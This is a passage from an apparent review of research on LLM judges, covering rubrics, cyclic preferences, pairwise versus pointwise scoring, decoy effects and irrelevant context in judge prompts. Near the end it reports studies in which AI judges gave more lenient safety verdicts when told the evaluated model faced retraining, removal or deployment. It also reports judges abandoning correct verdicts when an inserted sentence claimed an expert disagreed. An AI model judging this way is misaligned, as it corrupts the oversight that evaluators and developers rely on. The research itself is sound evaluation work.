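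The Condorcet paradox could also explain the extra contradictions. If the judge compared the two answers item by item and chose whichever won more items, it could produce cycles while following the rubric faithfully. The contradictions would then come from how the judge combined the items, and they wouldn't count against the idea that a fixed rubric prevents criteria from switching. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without the prompt or the individual verdicts. The scores show that rubrics made verdicts less dependent on order, but they provide no evidence that rubrics made verdicts on different pairs more consistent with each other.

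If judges are inconsistent because they lack a stated standard, they should be more consistent on questions that state one. SAGE's precise instruction-following questions do so by setting specific requirements for the answer. Yet eight of the thirteen judges were less consistent in this category than their own average, and GPT-5-Chat had an IPI of 0.571 there on the hard set, compared with 0.436 overall. Ten of the thirteen were more consistent than average in mathematics, where correctness is an obvious standard. The instruction-following result might be misleading if most of the six answers met the stated requirements, because the judge would then have had to choose on other grounds.

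### Missing controls

A rubric changes more than the stability of a judge's standard. It also gives the judge more text to read and specific things to look for, and it may change the kind of explanation the judge writes. Any of these could affect consistency. When Feng and colleagues told judges to give their verdict without explaining it first, DeepSeek-V3's IPI on the hard set fell from 0.467 to 0.349, a larger improvement than rubrics produced, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 0.413 to 0.649. Because dropping the explanation can change IPI this much in either direction, an experiment on rubrics needs to control for what the judge writes.

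Two partial controls in SAGE favor Feng and colleagues' interpretation. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium or high lowered its IPI by only about 3%, so more reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the benefit of rubrics.

The standard SAGE prompt already includes generic criteria for the judge to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail). Feng and colleagues also tried a version with similar criteria in a bulleted list, and they report that rewording the prompt made no material difference to the consistency of Qwen3-4B. This suggests that a rubric has to be specific to the question to be useful. But Qwen3-4B is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and it didn't have to work through the list item by item.

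Feng and colleagues also don't report how often the judge called a tie with and without rubrics. Ties can make a judge's IPI look better than it should, and a rubric could lead the judge to call more of them because two similar answers may easily pass the same items.

A better experiment would keep the judge, the number of items and the form of the reply the same, and change only the rubric:

- **Fixed rubric.** The judge uses one rubric, written for the question, on all 15 pairs.
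- **Generic rubric.** The judge uses the same general items for every question.
- **Mismatched rubric.** The judge uses a rubric written for some other question.
- **Changing rubric.** The judge uses a different rubric for each pair. All of them fit the question, and both orders of a pair share the same one.

If a generic or mismatched rubric lowered IPI as much as the fixed one, the benefit would come from the checklist format. The changing rubric tests situational preference more directly, because it makes the judge change standards between pairs, as judges are hypothesized to do. The judge still applies the same rubric to both orders of a pair, so IPI should be about as low as with the fixed rubric. Contradictions beyond order sensitivity should be clearly more frequent, provided the rubrics differ enough to favor different answers. If the rubrics differ that much and these contradictions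 are not clearly more frequent, keeping one standard across pairs matters less than Feng and colleagues think.

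## Drawing the criteria from the answers being compared

If a judge writes its rubric before reading any answers, two good answers may both pass every item, leaving the judge no reason to prefer either. Critics of this criteria-first procedure therefore want the judge to build its criteria from the differences between the two answers.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, describe a case where generic criteria failed. Someone asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or a back-end language, and two answers correctly explain that it is mainly front-end but can also run on a server. One answer is short and complete, while the other is long and full of headings but breaks off mid-sentence. The generic rubric covered only facts that both answers contained, so the judge decided on style and chose the longer one. When the rubric was instead drawn from the differences between the two answers,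 it required a complete answer, and the judge chose the short one. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges do worse with rubrics they write from the instruction alone than with rubrics written by people.

### Criteria drift

People find it hard to state their criteria in advance too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners used a tool, EvalGen, to build automatic checks on a language model's output. In the standard task, the model had to name up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets, and the participants graded its outputs with a thumbs up or down. Most of them changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift.

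Participants added some criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted others. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another saw that some outputs repeated the hashtag #Nike while others listed "Nike", and said of deciding whether to accept the version without the symbol, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

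In the study reported in *Who Validates the Validators?*, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A judge with a fixed rubric could make the same mistake. The paper argues that more time might not have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to the outputs. This is a guess, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

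Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested the idea by having domain experts, lay users and five language models write criteria for tasks in nutrition or maths teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing an output. The criteria drifted here as well, and all three groups wrote criteria about features of the output once they had seen it. Experts also responded to errors in the output and lay users to gaps in it, but the models did neither.

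Szymanski and colleagues warn that a model's criteria could overfit to flawed responses. For example, if neither bread answer warns against keeping the loaf in the fridge, a person might notice the omission, but a model might write criteria only about what the answers contain. This risk weakens the analogy between people and LLM judges.

### SALC, an early version

*Unveiling Context-Aware Criteria in Self-Assessing LLMs* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) describes SALC, a method in which a judge comparing two answers reads the question and both answers before writing its criteria. The judge then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on every criterion, and the answer's total is a weighted average of those scores. When the judge grades a single answer, it also sees a reference answer.

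The formulas let the judge weight the criteria differently for each answer, so the standard can shift even within one comparison. Suppose answer A gets 5 for its explanation and 2 for its advice, and answer B gets the reverse. If the judge gives explanation a weight of 0.8 and advice 0.2 for A, then swaps the weights for B, both answers score 4.4 because the judge has graded each mostly on what it does best.

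The gains were modest. With SALC, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 93.3% of the time on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary judge prompt. On AlpacaEval and MT-Bench it gained about 1.5 points. GPT-4 gained nothing on MT-Bench, and GPT-3.5 lost half a point on AlpacaEval. None of the baselines in these tests wrote criteria from the question alone, so the results don't show whether seeing the answers helped.

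### CDRRM, which learns from labeled preferences

CDRRM (Contrast-Driven Rubric Reward Model) trains a model to write rubrics that distinguish between two answers. Liu and colleagues started with 3,000 pairs, each with one answer labeled as preferred.

1. **Profile each answer.** A large model, Qwen3-235B, picks the relevant dimensions from a list of eight, such as factual accuracy and conciseness. For each one it notes whether the answer passes, quotes the evidence and cites the part of the question that makes it relevant.
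2. **Write the rubric.** The model reads both profiles and writes as few rules as it needs to tell the answers apart. It must be possible to check each rule on a single answer.
3. **Filter.** The model judges the pair again using the rubric. If its verdict disagrees with the label, the rubric is thrown out.
4. **Train the rubric writer.** A smaller model, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, learns to produce the surviving rubrics from the question and the two answers.
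5. **Judge new pairs.** The rubric writer produces a rubric for each new pair, and a judge model applies it.

The profiles make the model look for errors and gaps before it writes any criteria, which the models in Szymanski and colleagues' study failed to do on their own. This step seems to improve accuracy substantially. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a rubric-writing model trained without profiling, and 85.8% with the full method. The best version, a fine-tuned 14B judge, reached 88.3%. The strongest earlier rubric-based judge in the comparison, RM-R1-32B, scored 83.5%, and the strongest baseline of any kind, BR-RM-Qwen-8B, scored 85.2%.

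These figures are stronger evidence that analyzing the answers carefully helps than that merely seeing them does. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether the writer trained without profiling also read both answers. If it did, the comparison doesn't test criteria written without seeing the answers.

They also argue that rubrics written in a single step are redundant. Most examples in OpenRubrics, an existing dataset, had at least seven items, and deleting a few of them before retraining lowered accuracy by at most 0.42 points. But *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that those rubrics also came from contrasting preferred and rejected answers, so redundancy is evidently not limited to criteria written without seeing the answers.

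### OpenRS, which writes a rubric for every pair

Jia and colleagues' system, OpenRS, does not train the judge model. The fixed part of its standard is a meta-rubric, a general guideline on how to write rubrics, which criteria to put first and which failures to treat as unacceptable. Experts wrote the first version. A search program then tried additions, deletions and edits, and kept the versions that agreed best with human labels on about 2,000 pairs.

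For each new pair, the judge first analyses the question and sets red lines, such as facts that an answer must not get wrong. It then lists one to five decisive differences between the answers. The prompt tells it not to begin by considering what a good answer looks like, which is the opposite of Feng and colleagues' advice. Using the differences and the meta-rubric, the judge writes weighted criteria and gives the pair a score on each, from −2 if the first answer is clearly worse to 2 if it is clearly better. If only one answer crosses a red line, the score is 100 points against it. A program combines the scores:

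s = (w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where v is the score on a criterion and w its weight. The first answer wins if s is positive.

With Qwen3-235B as the judge, OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best of the trained models that give each answer a single score, averaged 84.3%. Judge size doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenRS also scored higher, 82.6% to 77.6%, when both systems used Qwen3-8B.

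Jia and colleagues also tested a version that writes its rubric from the question alone, which gives the most direct comparison between the two approaches. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench2 and on Chinese-language preferences from Chatbot Arena users.

| Version | RewardBench2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Sees both answers, but doesn't list the differences first | 88.9% | 80.6% |
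| Writes the rubric from the question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Uses the experts' original meta-rubric | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Writing the rubric without seeing the answers lowered agreement with human labels by 4.5 points on one benchmark and 6.8 on the other. This is good evidence that drawing criteria from the answers improves that agreement, especially where tastes vary. Going back to the original meta-rubric lowered agreement slightly more, so the part of the standard that stays the same for every pair contributed at least as much as the criteria written for each one.

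### Inheriting the labelers' tastes

Jia and colleagues object to deriving rubrics from preferred and rejected answers because the criteria can reflect the leanings of whoever chose between them. CDRRM's filter could have this effect, since it keeps rubrics that reproduce the labelers' choices and discards those that contradict them. If labelers tend to dislike headings, for example, a rubric that forbids headings will pass.

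One of Liu and colleagues' own examples seems to have this problem. Someone asks for an executive summary of a website. The preferred answer is a single paragraph, and the rejected one is a long report with headings and lists that breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric has two hard rules: the answer must not be cut off, and it must not include unrequested headings or bullet points. The first rule is fair to any answer, but many good executive summaries would break the second, which may be there only because the rejected answer had headings.

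The CDRRM prompt tells the model not to assume from a label which answer is better. But the model must also fill in a form that has a field for the expected winner, and must explain if the rubric predicts a different one.

Jia and colleagues' answer to the problem is that OpenRS never uses a preference label to write the rubric for a pair. Labels still influence the meta-rubric, since the search keeps whatever agrees with them, but any bias there is in one document that people can read and edit. Jia and colleagues also concede that a judge that can see both answers may form a preference before writing the criteria. It could then choose criteria that favor the answer it already prefers.

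### How separate rubrics produce a cycle

Of the three bread answers, A gives the correct cause and one tip, B gives a wrong cause and four tips, and C gives two tips and no cause. Suppose the judge writes a new rubric for each pair and combines the scores with OpenRS's formula. Positive scores favor the answer named first.

| Pair | Criteria for this pair | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Correct cause (weight 3): +2; practical tips (weight 1): −2 | +1.0 | A |
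| B and C | Practical tips (weight 2): +1; help with stale bread (weight 1): +2 | +1.33 | B |
| C and A | Practical tips (weight 2): +1; plain language (weight 2): +1; correct cause (weight 1): −2 | +0.4 | C |

Each rubric is defensible. When comparing A with B, the judge gives the cause a high weight because B's wrong cause is a serious error. When comparing B with C, it leaves the cause out because neither answer gives the correct one. When comparing C with A, it gives the cause a low weight because C only omits it, which seems less bad than getting it wrong. But with these rubrics, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

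The judge rates the answers consistently on each criterion. For instance, A is two points ahead of both others on the cause, and B is always ahead on tips. Using the first rubric for all three pairs would give the order A, B, C, and using either of the others would give B, C, A. The cycle comes entirely from switching rubrics. If the verdicts stay the same when the answers in each pair are presented in reverse order, TOV detects the cycle but IPI doesn't.

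OpenRS's red lines could prevent this cycle. If the judge treated a wrong cause as unacceptable in every pair, B would lose to both A and C. But the judge sets the red lines separately for each pair, after seeing both answers.

This matters for leaderboards and training, which need verdicts from different pairs to be consistent with each other, but not for someone choosing between only two answers.

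### Missing measurements

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues measure transitivity, whether by TOV or by a metric like the non-transitivity ratio from *TrustJudge* (2025), which is the share of answer groups that contain a cycle or a similar contradiction. It is therefore unknown how often pair-specific rubrics cause cycles in practice.

Liu and colleagues don't report an order-reversal rate either. They base their claim that CDRRM resists position bias on its accuracy of up to 83.4% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the best baseline scored 76.1%. Accuracy alone can't establish this, since it doesn't measure how many verdicts would change if the answers swapped places.

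Jia and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and record a pair as "Same" when the verdicts contradict each other. With Qwen3-235B, the verdicts contradicted each other on 6.3% of JudgeBench pairs and 20.1% of the Chinese preference pairs. During training, where one model writes all the answers, the rate rose from about 30% to 45%. They give no rate for the same judge without pair-specific rubrics, so it isn't clear whether the rubrics reduce these contradictions. In SAGE, a Qwen3-235B judge without rubrics was inconsistent on 33% of hard pairs, but the questions and answers were different. OpenRS's judge also writes a new rubric for each order, so some reversals may come from a change of criteria.

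The training setup also hides any cycles. To save computation, OpenRS compares each answer in a group with one randomly chosen answer, the anchor, and uses the result as that answer's score. These scores always produce a ranking, but the ranking can depend on the anchor. In the bread example, if the anchor itself scores 0, C ranks first when A is the anchor, A ranks first when B is, and B ranks first when C is.

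A judge can allow for criteria drift without writing a separate rubric for each pair. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares its participants to teachers, who revise a marking scheme as they read more work and then regrade the earlier papers. A judge could likewise read all six answers to a question, write one rubric and apply it to all 15 pairs. The criteria would then reflect real differences between the answers and stay the same for every pair. However, adding a seventh answer might change the rubric, and with it the verdict on two of the original six.

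## Scoring each answer on its own

However a judge gets its criteria, a comparison puts two answers in one prompt, where each can affect how the judge reads the other. Pointwise scoring avoids this by showing the judge one answer at a time. A judge that sees only answer A can't mark it down for using "recrystallises" by comparison with B's plainer advice.

*The Comparative Trap* suggests that comparing answers itself makes judges less accurate. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 listed the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and then chose between them. The researchers read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose.

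### Why scores always fit one ranking

Scoring each answer separately, like counting rubric passes, gives it one number that doesn't depend on its rival. If the judge scores the bread answers 7 for B, 6 for A and 4 for C, a program that turns those scores into verdicts can only rank them B, A, C, so IPI and TOV are both 0.

Scoring each answer on its own guarantees consistent comparisons only if the judge scores each answer once and the program reuses that score in every comparison. If the judge rescored an answer for each pair, random variation could bring cycles back. Treating close scores as ties also breaks the guarantee. If scores within one point of each other count as ties, then with scores of 7, 6 and 5, the first answer ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the first beats the third.

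A judge that gave every answer a random number would also have a perfect IPI and TOV, so these metrics can't measure the quality of a pointwise judge. A tester has to score the same answers again, with the same prompt and with reworded ones, and measure how much the scores change. Scoring each answer alone also doesn't remove bias from other kinds of context, such as an earlier score in the prompt, which can still shift the new score toward it.

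### How much the rival answer matters

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether changing an answer's style affects a judge more when it compares answers than when it scores them separately. They recorded which answer in each MT-Bench pair a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They instructed that model to leave the factual claims unchanged, including any mistakes. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7.

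Some of that gap may arise because scores are coarse. A bias that reverses a close comparison may be too small to lift one score above another, and a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Tripathi and colleagues adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so that each prompt had three formatting rules. One answer followed all three and the other broke at least one. Judges could identify the better answer in both formats, especially when the other broke several rules, so the scores did respond to real faults. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if it had broken only one or two rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

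They also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard to sound more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the rankings when the judge compared answers, but moved less when it scored each answer on its own.

This is good evidence about the judges in the study, which were 2024 Llama and Qwen models that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Formatting is also a favorable case for pointwise scoring, since a judge can check it without seeing another answer.

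### Third answers and decoys

More answers in the prompt mean more chances for one to affect another. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced an unrelated third answer that was listed last, the ranking of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.1% for the 70B version. When the replaced answer was listed first, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. These rates include any reversals caused by random variation.

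A decoy is an inferior extra option that makes a similar option look better. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had nine models rate the credibility of web articles about COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. Each prompt contained a correct article, an article with misinformation and a third article, which was random in the control condition and, in the decoy condition, more obviously false and on the same subtopic as the misinformation.

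The published results contain some errors. Claude 3 Haiku's averages are almost all identical to Llama-3-70B's, and two of Claude 3 Sonnet's significance tests indicate an increase where its averages fell. Excluding these two models leaves 21 usable results, from seven models tested on three topics each. The decoy significantly raised the rating of the misinformation in 12 of them and lowered it in three. GPT-4o's rating rose by 0.33 to 0.49 points on all three topics.

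Some of the rise may come from removing the random article, which was usually credible, rather than from adding the decoy. In both cases the judge scored the same misinformation differently depending on the articles around it, so asking for scores instead of comparisons is not enough to protect a judge from context. A developer who puts several answers in one prompt to save money, and asks for a score for each, gives up the main advantage of pointwise scoring.

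### What scores lose

A judge scoring from 1 to 10 might give every competent answer a 7 or 8, so many pairs would tie. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, when both answers followed every rule, judges scoring them separately gave identical scores 85–93% of the time, while judges comparing them directly called a tie only 2–7% of the time. The ties were correct in that test, but in training or answer selection, where the candidates differ slightly, the same narrow range of scores would hide real differences.

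One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge has a 60% chance of writing 7 and a 40% chance of writing 8, the answer gets 7.4. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Even with averaging, scoring is less accurate than comparison on ordinary answers. *The Comparative Trap* tested both methods on 358 chat pairs, using averaged scores. GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 90.2% of the time by scoring and 93.9% by comparing. For GPT-4, the figures were 88.6% and 95.8%.

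Scores also depend on how lenient the judge is. If a provider updates the judge model and the new version scores every answer half a point higher, an answer scored after the update has an advantage over one scored before it. When a judge compares two answers directly, the same leniency applies to both and cancels out.

Reading an answer alone does not always protect against superficial features either. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that people rated denser answers higher but favored accuracy when they compared two answers. This is roughly the reverse of what Tripathi and colleagues found in models. Preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagreed in 60% of cases for both people and AI judges.

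### Analysing separately, then comparing

*The Comparative Trap* proposes a compromise called PRePair, short for "pointwise reasoning within a pairwise evaluation framework":

1. The judge reads the question and answer A, and writes an analysis of A.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for answer B.
3. It then compares the two answers with the help of both analyses.

In one test, the question asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many uses of AI and the other described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 chose the list when it compared the answers directly, and praised its breadth. After it analysed the list separately and identified that the question asked for one example, it chose the vacuum cleaner.

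The judge can reuse the analysis of an answer in every comparison that includes that answer. Analyzing six answers adds six calls to the 30 that SAGE makes, and each comparison prompt gets longer.

The table shows agreement with human labels. The adversarial pairs come from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The MT-Bench pairs are ordinary chatbot answers.

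| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: PRePair | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparison | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

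With every judge, scoring answers separately worked better than comparing them on adversarial pairs, but worse on ordinary pairs. The MT-Bench scores were whole numbers, so ties probably explain part of their poor performance. PRePair recovered most or all of the loss on adversarial pairs for the two weakest judges, but lowered performance on ordinary pairs by up to three points.

Analysing each answer separately made almost no difference for GPT-4o. The paper also tested a version in which the judge analysed each answer in turn but could see both. GPT-3.5 reached only 37.6% on adversarial pairs with this version, so its improvement clearly came from reading the answers separately. GPT-4o scored exactly the same with both versions. This suggests that stronger judges are less easily misled by a rival answer and gain less when it is hidden. All of these models are now old, so current judges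 may gain even less.

PRePair also helps when the judge writes its own criteria first. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 reached 53.9% with self-written criteria alone, 54.2% with PRePair alone and 58.3% with both, so the two methods seem to fix partly different mistakes.

*SCAN* (2025) has the judge compare several auxiliary answers to the question, draw weighted criteria from their differences, and then score each real answer alone against those criteria. If the auxiliary answers stay the same, all the real answers are held to the same standard and can be ranked together by score. The criteria also reflect differences between answers that a rubric written from the question alone might miss.

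### How often scores and comparisons disagree

In SAGE, Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice. They averaged the two scores and checked whether the higher-scored answer also won the direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement, at 77.7% on the easy set and 41.5% on the hard set. The other twelve judges ranged from 46% to 70% on the easy set and from 20% to 41% on the hard set.

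Two unrelated coin tosses would agree half the time, so every judge did worse than chance on the hard set. It would be strange if scores regularly pointed to the wrong answer. Ties are a likelier explanation. Feng and colleagues' definition of agreement depends on one answer having the higher score, and it doesn't cover cases where neither does. If t is the share of pairs with tied scores, a is the rate of agreement on the rest, and every tied score counts as a disagreement, then

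agreement = (1 − t) × a.

GPT-5-Chat's 41.5% could result from tying on 17% of pairs and agreeing with itself at chance level on the rest, or from tying on half of the pairs and agreeing with itself 83% of the time when the scores differ. The first would be a serious problem, while the second would mostly reflect a coarse scale.

On the hard set, Llama-3.1-8B, the least consistent judge under order reversal, had 40.3% agreement between formats, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent, had only 32.5%. This also suggests ties, since a strong judge could give six competent answers the same high score, which would lower its agreement.

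Order sensitivity also lowers agreement between scores and pairwise verdicts. When swapping the two answers changes the verdict, as it did for 43.6% of hard pairs with GPT-5-Chat, the scores can match at most one of the two verdicts. If both orders count, agreement on the hard pairs can't exceed about 78%, even with perfect scores.

Feng and colleagues blame a poorly calibrated scoring scale and think the judge is more reliable when it compares answers. Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison could be at fault instead. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, and training a judge until its scores and comparisons agree wouldn't show which had been right. A developer would learn much more if the tie rate were reported separately, along with accuracy against known labels.

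### The case for comparison: lawyers grading legal answers

In an October review, *SoK*, Nagl (2026) calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics when the aim is to order answers by quality. Nagl's main evidence is an experiment in which lawyers graded the same kinds of answers with both methods. Their comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did.

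*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) used 30 tasks typical of work at large US law firms, such as drafting a memo on a merger. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. The 51 participating lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs.

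| Measure | Comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 makes comparison look far more accurate than any one lawyer was, because it pools many comparisons. Each pair of levels got about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison had an independent 67% chance of being right, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't improve the rubric scores in the same way if the rubric fails to reward what separates the levels. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric items were ties.

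The bigger problem is that the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 comparisons with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers repeat the comparisons. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 points of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With equal lengths, lawyers would then have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time, which isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scores.

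Comparison may have done well here partly because it responds strongly to a surface feature, as its critics say it does. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased toward length, though, because a longer legal answer may well contain more useful analysis.

The experiment is also a poor test of scoring answers in isolation. Each lawyer in the rubric condition scored all three answers to a task, so earlier answers could influence later scores. The rubric scorers also had a fixed list of items, while the others could weigh anything they liked, so the two conditions differed in more than format. The results are clearer evidence against these particular rubrics than against pointwise scoring.

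All eight LLM judges that Yang and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, favoring the higher level more often when comparing answers than when scoring them with the rubric. For GPT-5.4, the rubrics' penalty points caused part of the problem. Better answers earned more points but also lost more, and removing the penalties substantially improved its rubric rankings.

Nagl objects that the three levels differed in every quality at once, whereas real answers tend to differ in which legal issues they cover, which rubrics record well. Nagl also cites a study of 205 student scripts from four US law exams, in which GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professors' when it used their rubrics. Comparing the scripts in pairs with the same rubrics brought no improvement. Comparison also doesn't show whether a script passes, because the best of several failing scripts still wins every comparison.

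## Keeping irrelevant information out of the judge's input

A judge's prompt may contain old scores, reviewers' notes or the author's name, even when the judge scores each answer on its own. People who favor removing this information doubt that a language model can reliably ignore it. Deleting an old score, rather than telling the judge to disregard it, guarantees that the score has no influence, whichever model does the judging.

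In many clinical trials, the clinicians who assess patients don't know which treatment each patient received, because that knowledge could affect their assessment. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* applies the same reasoning to LLM judges.

### Earlier scores and labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judges on 20 texts, which GPT-5.2 wrote to be "competent but not exceptional". Each judge scored each text from 0 to 5 with no extra information, with a note calling the text a revision, and with a fuller note that added an attempt number and a random prior score below 4. The researchers made 192,000 calls, 100 for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature.

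The fuller note led seven of the eight judges to give lower scores. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of texts that reached the passing score of 4 fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

The judges may have reacted more to the sign of an earlier failure than to the prior score. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without a note and 4.36 with the fuller note, and the average was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note that only called the text a revision also lowered the average, to 4.80, so deleting the score alone might not be enough.

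A second experiment used 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted the messages into three categories, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 reclassified those 222, it corrected 48 (21.6%) without the old label in its input and 25 (11.3%) with it. Showing the old label therefore reduced corrections by 48%.

The researchers put a wrong label in the prompt for each of the 219 messages that the older classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label, it changed its answer to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%).

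Every old label in these tests was wrong by design. In the working system, about half would have been right, so agreeing with them would sometimes have helped. The experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies that leave the information in place. One was a warning that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes must not influence the judgment. The other was an instruction to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. They tested both with GPT-4.1 on a single summary:

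| Prompt | Score without the note | Score with the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning did not reduce the note's effect, and step-by-step reasoning increased it. With the warning, the scores with the note rose from 3.82 to 4.04, but the score without the note rose by about as much. A developer who looked only at the scores with the note could easily conclude, wrongly, that the warning had halved the note's effect.

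The warning did better on the compliance messages. Accuracy was 74.4% with or without a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts switched to that label, compared with 20 of 149 with step-by-step reasoning. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the older classifier's errors when it saw the old label (22.5%) than when it didn't (29.7%).

Irrelevant information can sway judges even when they can check the evidence themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. When one added sentence claimed that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, a judge reversed up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In at least two thirds of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then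 overrode it to agree with the expert.

A warning reduced the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts that a contradicting sentence overturned, from 18% to 5%. But because the sentence always contradicted the judge, it was right whenever the judge was wrong, and the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the sentence corrected, from 30% to 12%.

At these rates, a judge that is 80% accurate on its own would be about 72% accurate with the expert's sentence and 78% accurate with the warning added. Deleting the sentence works better than adding the warning if the judge's own accuracy is above about 71%. For a weaker judge, a contradicting opinion could be worth keeping.

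### Consequences for the model under evaluation

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta and colleagues asked three judges whether each of 1,520 answers was safe. The answers ranged from harmless to openly dangerous. The system prompt was either neutral or included one of three statements: a threat of retraining, a threat of permanent removal, or a promise that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

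In the most prominent result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B labeled 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers unsafe with the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% with the statement about deployment. The drop is surprising because the prospect of millions of users is a reason to be stricter.

Most of the other effects were smaller. Across the 72 comparisons with the neutral prompt in the detailed tables for the two safety benchmarks, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the statement, but simple averages of the figures in their tables give 0.3 to 2.6 points.

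Greater leniency doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B mislabeled 10% of the safe answers as unsafe with the neutral prompt, and 7.3% with each of the three statements.

Only DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its traces for phrases about the consequences and found none. If that is right, nobody could identify the affected verdicts by reading the traces, which is a strong argument for removing statements about the consequences from the judge's input.

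The count of zero may mean that the search was faulty, though. The search terms included ordinary expressions such as "consequence", "production" and "I need to be careful", and one would expect at least a few of them to appear in thousands of traces about harmful requests.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers often run many items through one conversation to save money, which leaves the judge's earlier verdicts in its input. In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested how these earlier verdicts affect 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy.

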